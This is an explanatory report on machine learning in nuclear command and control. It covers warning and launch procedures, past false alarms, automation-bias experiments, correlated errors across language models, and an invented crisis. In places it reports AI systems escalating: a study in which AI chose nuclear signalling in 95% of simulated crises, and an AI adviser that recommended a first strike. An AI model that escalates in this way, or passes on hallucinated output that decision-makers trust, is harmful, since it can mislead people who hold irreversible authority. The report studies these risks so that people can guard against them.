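# AI in nuclear launch decisions: when guardrails or bans are needed, and how modelling and wargaming can show it

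## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where AI enters it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, procedures, sensors and networks through which a state's leaders receive warning of an attack, decide how to respond, and send or withhold orders to launch nuclear weapons. Automation has been part of NC3 since the 1950s, when American air-defence computers began to process radar data. In the past decade, armed forces have also adopted machine learning, in which software learns rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of this newer software is used in intelligence, planning and office systems outside NC3, but the output of these "nuclear-adjacent" systems can still reach the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

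In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, sees clear value and little risk in many military uses of AI. But he writes that thorough evaluation might reveal cases in which the cumulative effects are so adverse that "guardrails, other proactive actions, or outright prohibitions are necessary" to prevent the launch of a nuclear weapon in error. A guardrail here means a condition or technical limit under which a military may use a tool. A proactive action, such as a safety review or a longer time for decision, lowers the danger in advance without restricting any particular tool. A prohibition bans a use even if safeguards are in place.

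Shanahan's statement is conditional, and he did not claim to have found such a case. He also holds that no existing model or simulation captures the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis, which makes the evaluation he asks for hard to carry out. The difficulty is in judging the cumulative effect. A program that flags suspicious radar tracks and another that drafts intelligence summaries may each pass inspection, but a president who receives the output of both cannot tell how much of the information came from each.

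### From detection to launch order

US doctrine separates nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the means of exercising it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, by Shanahan's count. NC3 as a whole must ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, two demands that are in tension.

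*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows the American sequence through an imagined Russian first strike. Infrared satellites would probably detect the attack first, from the heat of the rocket motors. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the shortest flight paths over the Arctic. Before treating a warning as firm, the United States requires indications from independent kinds of sensor ("dual phenomenology"), because a fault that misleads an infrared detector is unlikely to mislead a radar at the same time.

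Officers then hold a series of conferences over secure lines. In the early ones, they assess the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, they convene a missile attack conference to confirm the details and discuss possible responses. Its participants include the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the country's nuclear forces. Each conference follows a script so that information moves quickly and someone records the decisions.

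In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase, the "football", which holds war plans and communications equipment. The president chooses a prepared option, or one that planners have adapted to the crisis, and proves his identity with codes from a card. The Pentagon's command centre turns the order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and transmits it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed authenticators, and two people must independently confirm it and act on it. On most US weapons, an electronic lock called the permissive action link also prevents arming without the right code. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but land-based missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

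According to Hays, an intercontinental attack may allow as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and a regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic one only minutes. A state that launches on warning, meaning after sensors report an attack but before it lands, has to fit every step above into that time. Detection and the first conferences take up some of it before the president hears anything, and transmission and launch take up more afterwards, so only the remainder is available for deliberation. The United States is deliberately vague about whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first detonations, or ride out the whole attack and rely on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with surviving forces.

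Other decisions would take longer. Shanahan points out that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate, and even Hays's scenario opens with months of cyberattacks, including attempts to poison AI training data. In that scenario, Russia disperses its mobile missiles, satellites pick up ambiguous heat signatures, and US forces move up through the five levels of alert. Analysts in such a crisis have time to question a software output, but there are also far more outputs to question, and a conclusion can pass from a summary into a briefing and then into a plan without any record of where it came from. The slow phase also affects the fast one, because by the time a missile warning arrives, leaders already have a view of what the adversary intends and will interpret the warning accordingly.

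### Two false alarms

Two Cold War incidents show what people have contributed at the warning stage. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, retold both in the journal *Survival*, and RTVI's Russian-language news report *Американский Think Tank* carried long extracts. In one, on 5 October 1960, a radar station at Thule, Greenland, sent the North American air-defence command, NORAD, a computer-generated warning of a Soviet missile attack, with a stated probability of 99.9 percent. Before NORAD had informed the president, it learned from the station that the warning was false because the new radar's signals had bounced off the Moon as it rose over Norway.

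On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, received a report that five American Minuteman missiles would arrive within 20 minutes. Procedure required him to pass the warning up the chain of command. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would use far more than five missiles, so he judged the alarm false and did not report an attack.

At Thule, the people involved found a physical cause that the program could not represent. The computer's 99.9 percent confidence level depended on its assumptions, one of which was that such echoes came from missiles. Petrov had no better sensor data than his computer and drew instead on knowledge of strategy from outside the warning system.

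Orlando adds that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, given the tension between Moscow and Washington, but no record can confirm this. Orlando also acknowledges that Petrov took a risk, because if the missiles had been real, his silence could have prevented the Soviet Union from retaliating. Doubt turned out to be right in both cases, but two cases are too few to show how often it would be.

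These incidents can support arguments for or against using AI. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, notes that equipment failures caused several past false alarms, and that software that detects unusual sensor readings might identify a faulty sensor sooner than an operator could. Agahi also cautions that a system may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. Petrov could check the computer's report against his own knowledge because the two were separate. If one program merges sensor data, intelligence and strategic context into a single assessment, the officer who receives it has less independent information to check it against.

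### The five functions and the uses of AI in each

Shanahan, following US doctrine, lists five functions of nuclear command and control: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The list Hays takes from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review includes missile warning as a separate item. AI could be used in every function, though the stakes are much higher in some than in others.

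**Force management** covers the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes machine-learning programs that can search equipment data for patterns that precede a breakdown, and other tools that can help train operators. A mistaken maintenance forecast may leave a weapon unavailable, which is serious for deterrence, but it does not create a false warning of attack. Shanahan counts related work on warhead design, weapon safety and security among the uses with clear value and minimal risk.

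**Planning** means developing and modifying plans for using nuclear weapons. Software could simulate an adversary's reactions or assemble new options during a crisis. Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, warned in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that leaders with little time might receive a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms. He would keep AI out of nuclear target selection entirely. His concern applies even if the president can choose freely, because everyone in the room might overlook an option that the software left out.

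AI has more possible uses in **situation monitoring** than in any other part of the process. Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and circulating information on forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and world events. It includes both missile warning, which has to be done in minutes, and slower intelligence work. Programs can combine readings from many sensors, or compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Computer vision, the automated analysis of images, can track mobile launchers and perhaps submarines. Language-processing software can scan diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension, and predictive programs can estimate the probability of an attack. All these uses influence what leaders believe before anyone has proposed using a weapon.

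**Decision-making** is the assessment, review and consultation that precede an order. The relevant AI tools are decision support, meaning software that summarises, predicts or recommends but leaves the choice to a person. Hays imagines a tool like a wargame that runs almost in real time, using databases and fresh intelligence to estimate how an adversary would respond to a given American move. He also makes the best case for AI in the fast scenario, which is that clearer and more certain warning data would leave time for longer conferences among more people. That benefit depends on procedure, since commanders may use the minutes they save to deliberate or to act sooner. Kimball expects the appeal of operating faster to crowd out oversight.

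**Force direction** means carrying out decisions to execute or terminate a strike, or to destroy or disable weapons. AI might reroute messages around jamming, help authenticate orders, or detect tampering. Automatic launch would also fall under force direction. Hays notes that permissive action links slow the process by design to allow final human checks, and software tuned for speed would work against that purpose.

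### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and researchers usually describe how much they leave to a machine by where a person sits in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves, so a launch system would wait for the president's decision, however long that took. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, so it would send the launch order unless someone cancelled it before a deadline. With humans *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time, so it would send the order as soon as its sensor readings met preset criteria.

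The human in the loop may be a lower-level official rather than the head of state. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union deployed a system named Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call semi-autonomous. It monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not reach the top leadership, it would automatically pass launch authority to the lower-level official who operated it. A person would still have to decide whether to launch, but automation would have determined who that person was and when they received the authority.

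The terms also describe single actions, and a launch decision involves many. A program may merge thousands of sensor readings without anyone's approval while the launch order still requires the president's decision. In March 2025 testimony quoted by Mishra and Reiner, General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said the United States would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch order, but the commitment doesn't specify which acts of informing are critical or what the person has to do. An officer who checks the raw data and one who presses a button to accept the software's assessment are both in the loop. For much the same reason, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control",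 as The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported. Without a shared definition, both could use the same words for different degrees of autonomy.

### What is in use and what is planned

Nuclear early-warning systems have long used rule-based programs to identify a launch, calculate its trajectory and send the result to human operators for validation. Mishra and Reiner count these programs as a narrow form of AI. Many are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, and engineers can trace how the program reached it. In November 2026 Agahi still described American early warning as semi-automated, with people interpreting the incoming data.

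There is less evidence for machine learning in the warning chain. The clearest example in Mishra and Reiner's primer is Pathfinder, a NORAD program that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Operators had previously worked with separate systems that each showed only part of it. The primer's source is a 2021 trade-press article, which does not establish how much Pathfinder contributes to a nuclear warning today. The primer also describes language-processing tools and expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning) as already in use in nuclear command, but it names no specific system. Those passages are better read as claims about what is likely than as a list of what is in use.

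Several other projects were still in development when last described in public. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was writing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Agahi cites plans announced in 2026 by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, for AI that connects satellite, radar and intelligence data. Hays reports that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a large Pentagon effort to link sensors and weapons across all the services, concerns conventional operations, but Hays considers its tools directly relevant to nuclear modernisation. Decision aids for commanders are mostly described as prospects. *Stratcom Commander*,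 a trade-press report from GovCIO Media, describes AI tools that "can" model missions quickly and support leaders' choices, but does not report that STRATCOM has them in service.

*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a 2026 investigation in The New Republic, argues from government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it leaves the ground. These operations require predicting that a launch is coming. An error would then come earlier than those at Thule and in Petrov's bunker, when no missile is in flight and no second sensor can confirm or refute the warning. The article infers this trend from scattered records and does not show that any such system now informs nuclear decisions.

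Nuclear operations do not appear to lead the Pentagon's use of AI. In an interview with the website War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp (2026) said that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat". They said work continues on cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but that the department's main effort is in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and business functions. Hays found no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3.

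### Why "no evidence" and "integral" can both be true

In September 2025 Shanahan said he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor at STRATCOM, seemed to contradict this when he told a congressional committee that "AI and ML are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" (ML stands for machine learning).

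The two statements are mostly compatible as worded. Correll, whose testimony Kimball quotes, was describing an initiative to build an "AI-first" workforce and the use of AI to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. STRATCOM's mission includes much intelligence, planning and staff work, and AI can be integral to all of it without any machine-learning component between a satellite's detection and a president's order. Shanahan limited his claim to *direct* integration and called indirect integration, through nuclear-adjacent systems, all but certain. His list of dangers accordingly includes cascading errors, AI in adjacent systems, language models and autonomous agents, and much of it lies outside the formal launch chain.

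The reconciliation has weak points. If rule-based software counts as AI, AI has been part of early warning for decades, and Shanahan's statement holds only for newer techniques. Cotton's March 2025 testimony is harder to reconcile with that statement. He spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which implies that the gap still existed and that STRATCOM wanted to close it. That looks like some evidence of intent, six months before Shanahan wrote that there was none. Shanahan's statement can still be true if "directly" refers to the steps that produce a warning or a launch order, not the architecture around them, but the public record does not show where STRATCOM draws that line.

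The risk of a mistaken launch may depend less on the line between NC3 and other systems than on the information that crosses it. A language model that helps an analyst summarise Russian troop movements is not part of NC3 under any definition, but its summary can still reach the president in a briefing. Shanahan warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their understanding. Neither his assurance nor Correll's testimony includes any measure of how often that happens.

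### Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states

Nearly all of the detail above comes from the United States because it publishes doctrine, budgets and testimony. Outsiders know far less about the other eight nuclear-armed states.

Russia's best-known precedent is Perimeter, but open accounts do not establish whether its present form contains any machine learning. Russia told other governments in May 2026 that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear affairs, but the passage Kimball quotes does not mention any system or procedure. Presidents Xi Jinping of China and Joe Biden of the United States affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in November 2024, according to both governments' read-outs. Their affirmation also leaves open what software informs the decision. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote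 in February 2026, according to The Straits Times, that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. These signs come from outside observation, which cannot show which of the five functions a tool serves or how far an officer may overrule it.

Even less is public about how Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would decide to launch, or where AI enters the process. Shanahan notes that the boundary between nuclear and conventional systems is even more blurred in some nuclear-armed states than in the United States, which also makes the process harder to reconstruct. Orlando points out that neighbours such as India and Pakistan would have less time to react than the half hour or so that an intercontinental missile allows, and that advanced hypersonic or radar-evading weapons could leave as little as three minutes. He says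 this pressure has led some experts to argue for an AI-based Dead Hand.

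## How several small AI effects add up to a launch risk

An AI tool can make a nuclear launch more likely even if it has no authority over the launch. It can change what leaders believe, how sure they are, or how much time they think they have, and a change that is harmless alone may be dangerous when combined with another. An interaction effect is the part of the combined effect that appears only when two or more changes are present at once. For example, an officer who trusts a warning computer too readily does no harm while the computer is right, and a computer that is sometimes wrong does little harm while officers check its output. But if the computer gives a false warning and the officer does not check it, the warning goes up the chain of command.

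Shanahan lists four areas where such effects could compound. The areas overlap, and he does not rank them, though he thinks language models are arguably the more immediate and underestimated risk.

| Shanahan's pathway | What could go wrong | Mechanism in this section |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading effects and emergent behaviour | A flawed or manipulated model misleads other systems, or several models together behave in ways nobody programmed; people under stress trust the result | Passed-on and shared errors; automation bias |
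| AI in adjacent systems | Conventional sensors, weapons and networks shape nuclear decisions indirectly | Output without a label |
| Large language models | Generated text enters assessments that feed nuclear planning | Output without a label; shared errors |
| AI agents | Programs that act on their own initiative behave unpredictably across networks | Passed-on errors, with fewer people between systems |

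Elsewhere in the article, he treats faster decisions and the tracking of submarines and mobile launchers as threats to stability between nuclear powers. They belong in the same account because both affect how leaders respond to a warning that some other fault may have corrupted.

### Errors that models pass on or share

An error can pass from one program to another when the first program's output is the second's input. For example, if a system that estimates the chance of attack uses an intelligence summary from a language model, an error in the summary changes the estimate. Unconnected programs can also make the same mistake because their makers trained them on the same data or used the same design. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault causes errors in several safeguards that people had assumed were independent.

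Nuclear warning is a likely place for shared faults. History offers few nuclear crises on which to train a model, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, so developers would have to fall back on simulations. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), an algorithm that learns from thousands of simulated surprise attacks may pick up patterns that mean nothing outside the simulation, and then mistake a conventional strike for the opening of a nuclear one. Two contractors who use the same simulations could easily build the same false patterns into their systems. An adversary who tampered with the shared data could produce the same result on purpose.

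The best measurements of shared error come from outside the military. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models answer multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between highly accurate models from different companies. One pair, from Google and a firm called Writer, gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any link between the models.

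Those results weaken the case for buying two leading models to get a second opinion. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others, and the graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. However, random guessing is a weak baseline for judging agreement. Some wrong options tempt both people and models, so some of the agreement may come from the questions. The study also used exam questions and job applications, which are very different from missile tracks.

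An error shared by several warning systems would look to the president like agreement between them. The American requirement for two independent kinds of sensor gives less protection if one program processes both signals or if two programs learned from the same simulations. Tao warns in *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, that an operator could face several opaque systems that seem to agree independently when one has misled the rest. People have the best chance of catching the error if they see the separate sensor readings before software merges them.

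AI could also make false alarms rarer. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early-warning systems could help prevent escalation, provided governments understand the risks better. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, expects the most benefit where the task is narrow and the design includes oversight and a redundant system. The detector of faulty sensors that Agahi suggests would fit that description if detecting faults were its only task, since it would add a check and leave the existing ones in place. A program that replaced the comparison between satellite and radar data would not fit, because it would remove an existing check.

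### Automation bias under stress

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. People may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

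An experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, tested who is most prone to the bias. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person made ten identifications, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some of the aircraft's features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was correct.

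About 20 percent of people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent of those with a middling background and 16 percent of those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Self-confidence also mattered, as participants who had got every practice round right switched less often than those who had got none right. A well-tested human analyst swayed people more than a well-tested algorithm did. Much of the advice was right, so these percentages show how often advice changed people's answers, not how often it led them into error.

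*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured how people responded to good and bad AI advice separately. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. Counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

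Military training is a plausible reason for the gap, but the experiment did not isolate it, and the civilians had taken the survey three years before the cadets. The cadets were also no better at accepting correct advice. Both groups rejected it in about 44 or 45 percent of the rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. An officer in a warning centre would make the same mistake by ignoring a program's correct finding that a sensor was faulty.

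Cadets switched more often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they believed it was still in training (4.6 percent). That is sensible, but any program in a nuclear warning centre will be described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies, so a good record may make a rare failure harder to catch.

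Tao's own experiment was much smaller but came closer to a launch decision. In it, 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 1 minute 45 seconds for each. They saw 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and chose whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned the outcome. In the last, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the supposed AI adviser put the chance of attack at 67 percent and recommended a strike. Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those with no AI adviser and 9.1 percent of those who had seen the AI fail badly once before.

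With groups of this size, the difference is about eight people. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same advice from a human, so trust in any credible adviser might explain the result. According to Tao, the effect could be smaller in a real crisis because senior officials would make more effort and might be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. It could also be larger, because they would be under more stress and some would have years of good experience with the system instead of four short encounters.

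AI Frontiers' commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgment. That may well be true of presidents, but it is less reassuring about the officers who validate a warning, because they must confirm or reject a machine's output under time pressure. In Tao's experiment, the AI's assessment raised participants' own estimates of the danger, so they were not acting against their own judgment. Automation bias also affects the validating officer, who is the person best placed to stop a false alarm. Participants in a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists held in February 2025 also worried that people who rely on machines for years may gradually lose the skill to do without them.

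### Where the saved minutes go

Experts disagree about whether faster software would give leaders the extra time that Hays hopes for. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025), an account of the same workshop, reports that some participants welcomed the prospect, while others feared that quick analysis would speed up a conflict.

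Evidence from conventional war suggests that US commanders used much of the time AI saved them to carry out more strikes. With the Maven Smart System, which helps US forces identify targets, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could do work comparable to that of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to press reports that Kahn and colleagues cite, the system gave senior commanders the information for a decision in minutes instead of hours or days. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of that war, according to AI Frontiers.

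Nuclear forces may not behave the same way. As the same commentary points out, their targets are mostly large and chosen in advance, and they do not fight in short cycles of finding and hitting targets, so the military gains less from speed. A president with only one decision to make also does not need to make decisions at a faster rate.

Whether saved minutes go to deliberation probably depends on how the decision is timed and whether leaders think they can safely wait. If the president has to choose by a fixed time before impact and officers confirm a warning three minutes sooner, there are three more minutes for discussion. But if each step begins as soon as the last one ends, the decision just comes three minutes earlier. A president who is confident that enough weapons will survive an attack can use all the available time, or ride out the attack altogether. One who expects to lose the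 weapons has a reason to act as soon as an option is available.

An adversary can also use AI to shorten the time leaders have to decide again. AI Frontiers attributes part of the threat from hypersonic weapons to AI-enabled guidance, which lets them manoeuvre around sensors and escape detection for longer. Leaders under that sort of pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days and dropped them later. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Paul, 2026) uses the same crisis as an example of how misperception and rigid assumptions can bring nuclear powers close to disaster. Until the launch order goes out, the president can halt the process by not choosing an option, but someone has to give a reason for waiting while there is still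 time to hear it.

### Output that reaches leaders without a label

Unlike a missile warning, which comes from a known source, a language model's summary can reach a leader's briefing with no record of its origin. These models sometimes hallucinate, which Saltini describes as confidently producing incorrect output that their training data does not support, and the error stays in the text as it is passed on. Each editor shortens the text and can easily cut a note about how an analyst drafted the first version.

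The analyst is the last person certain to know that a model was involved, and so has the best chance of stopping the error. A senior official can ask later where a claim came from, but would need a reason to suspect it. Even leaders who would not defer to AI could accept the error, because they do not know that a model was involved.

Software can also influence the other side's leaders. The Arms Control Association describes a planning tool that helps commanders choose targets in a conventional war. If its training data is poor, the tool may give too little weight to the enemy's use of the same command posts for nuclear and conventional forces. Strikes on those posts could look to the enemy like the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons. The planners would have to notice this danger before approving the strikes, but they might assume that the software had already taken it into account.

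Unlabelled AI output can also reach leaders as forged material. According to AI Frontiers, deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images or spread them online. AI Frontiers does not connect any of these episodes to a nuclear decision. The early steps towards a launch risk therefore have some factual basis, since US agencies are testing generative tools and leaders sometimes believe false images, but it is still conjecture that an unlabelled output would change a decision about nuclear weapons.

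The same tools may also correct human errors. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought that AI could offset people's biases and provide more balanced analysis. For that to help, leaders would need to see the software's view separately from the analysts', because they couldn't compare the two in a summary that blends them.

### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

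States put nuclear missiles on submarines and trucks so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a first strike. AI could make these forces easier to find by combining data from satellites, radar, drones and underwater sensors. Shanahan warns that a state which loses confidence in its ability to retaliate has a stronger incentive to strike first in a crisis.

The danger is probably more immediate for mobile missile launchers on land than for submarines. The Arms Control Association notes that navies have yet to master the technologies, such as laser sensing and magnetic detection, that might make submarines easy to find. Mobile launchers could become much more vulnerable in the near term, because swarms of reconnaissance drones can watch the roads while algorithms detect patterns in their crews' routines. These are forecasts, and the source reports no case in which AI has deprived a state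 of its ability to retaliate.

Merely believing that an enemy could find its launchers would be enough to change a state's behaviour. Su and colleagues expect that a state worried about its second strike may adopt launch on warning, and may automate further for fear of missing a real attack. Doubt about survival also makes a false warning more convincing, because an enemy that knows where the launchers are has more to gain from a surprise attack. Waiting for confirmation then seems more dangerous. Petrov reasoned that five missiles were too few for a first strike, but that reasoning would not help a state that had only a few launchers and thought the enemy had found them.

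Better tracking can also be stabilising. Shanahan mentions more consistent detection of an adversary's systems and better verification of arms control agreements, and satellite images of launchers parked in their garrisons might calm a nervous government. Where better tracking is destabilising, a state can best interrupt its effects in peacetime, when it decides whether to rely on launch on warning. During an alert, interrupting them depends on a leader who is willing to ride out an attack that advisers believe is real.

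### An invented crisis

Orvia and Kelmark are hypothetical neighbouring nuclear powers. Orvia's nuclear force consists of thirty missiles on trucks. Kelmark holds an exercise in which its drones and image-recognition software, working as designed, locate most of these missiles. Orvia's generals conclude that the missiles might not survive a first strike, and the government adopts launch on warning.

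In October, warships from Orvia and Kelmark collide in a disputed strait, and both countries raise their alert levels. An analyst in Orvia's naval intelligence service, which has no role in nuclear command, uses a language model to summarise intercepted messages. In trials, 98 of every 100 summaries were accurate, better than the navy required. In one message, a Kelmark officer asks whether a missile brigade has enough fuel, but the summary states that the brigade is fuelling. The analyst checks most of the summaries, but not this one. By evening the claim is in the national intelligence briefing, with no mention of the model.

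After processing the briefing, a forecasting program raises its estimated probability of an attack within two days from 5 to 30 percent. Kelmark's military trucks are moving away from a flood, but a second program, from a different supplier, analyses satellite images and classifies the movement as dispersal for war. Both suppliers trained their programs on the defence ministry's simulated attacks, in which trucks always dispersed before a launch. Both programs passed the ministry's tests, which used the same simulations.

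At 3:10 a.m., a fuel store catches fire at a Kelmark missile base and a satellite detects the heat. Orvia's warning software combines the signal with the forecast and the image report, and within 40 seconds it rates a launch as probable. The same assessment used to take staff almost four minutes. The software meets its speed requirements, and its false alarm rate is well below the limit. The duty officer has worked with it for two years and has never known it to be wrong. She has passed every drill by confirming the warning when the indicators agreed. She now has one minute to decide, sees that three indicators agree, and confirms the warning.

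Under Orvia's procedures, the leaders' conference begins as soon as the officer confirms a warning. The president joins three minutes earlier than under the old system, and four minutes before ground radar could show whether any missile is in the air. One adviser tells her there are three separate signs of an attack. Another reminds her that Kelmark knows where the launchers are. She can still wait for the radar, but nobody in the room knows that the heat signal is the only evidence that doesn't depend on the faulty summary or the ministry's simulations.

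Every part of this chain performed within its specification. The summary's error was among the 2 percent that the navy had accepted, and the software turned a real heat signal into a warning using context its designers meant it to use. An invented case can show that such a chain is coherent, but not how likely it is, and this one depends on the fire breaking out at the wrong moment. But it does show why testing each component separately would miss the problem. The ministry never tested the two programs on data from outside its simulations, and nobody tested the officer with a false warning that looked well supported.

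### Which combinations could justify intervention

A combination of effects deserves most concern when one effect removes people's chance to stop another. On present evidence, the strongest candidate is a shared error in warning software combined with automation bias and little time for checking. The shared error produces false agreement, and the officer who should question it is rushed and used to alerts being correct. Separate experiments support two parts of this combination. Kim and colleagues measured common errors across models, and the aircraft and crisis experiments measured undue trust. No public experiment has combined them in a working warning centre. The case for acting anyway is that the warning stage is late, fast and close to a launch order, which cannot be undone for land-based missiles.

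Unlabelled intelligence becomes more dangerous when it also feeds the warning system. During a crisis that lasts weeks, a sceptical reader will often question a mistaken summary, or another report will contradict it. But if a program also uses that summary to interpret a satellite signal, the interpretation will appear to confirm the mistake. A language model that recommends a response could add to the pressure to launch, since King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes escalation in such simulations. The evidence for this combination of effects is weaker, but an outsider with access could check whether a single input reaches the president by two routes, which is the condition that makes the combination dangerous.

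There is little reason to intervene in maintenance forecasting or logistics software as long as its output stays out of warning and attack assessment. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop took much the same view of low-risk uses, and they knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to extend AI in nuclear command. Officials therefore have no agreed way to tell when several uses that are acceptable individually become unacceptable in combination.

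The combination of better tracking and launch on warning has the least direct evidence, but its consequences may be the widest. It removes the option of waiting, which a leader needs to survive any of the other errors. The two systems also belong to different countries. In the invented crisis, Kelmark owned the tracking software and Orvia owned the warning system, so neither government could have found the combined effect by testing only its own equipment.

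## Calculating the combined risk with models

Testing components one at a time cannot show how often several faults will occur together, but a model can combine the test results to estimate this. Engineers have done this for nuclear reactors since the 1970s with probabilistic risk assessment, a set of methods that break a rare disaster into more ordinary events and calculate how often those events would coincide. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford professor Martin Hellman notes that these methods can estimate the risk of catastrophes that have never happened and can reveal paths to nuclear use that analysts might otherwise overlook. He also warns that applying them to deterrence poses significant challenges.

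### How a fault tree works

A fault tree starts with the disaster, called the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. Here the top event is a launch in response to a mistaken warning. Logic gates join the events below it. An AND gate means all of them must happen. For example, a false alarm must occur, officers must pass it on, and the president must order a launch. An OR gate means any one of them is enough, as when either a satellite or a radar could produce the false alarm. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study by a US expert committee, also describes event trees, which start with an initiating event such as an alarm and work forwards through everything that could follow.

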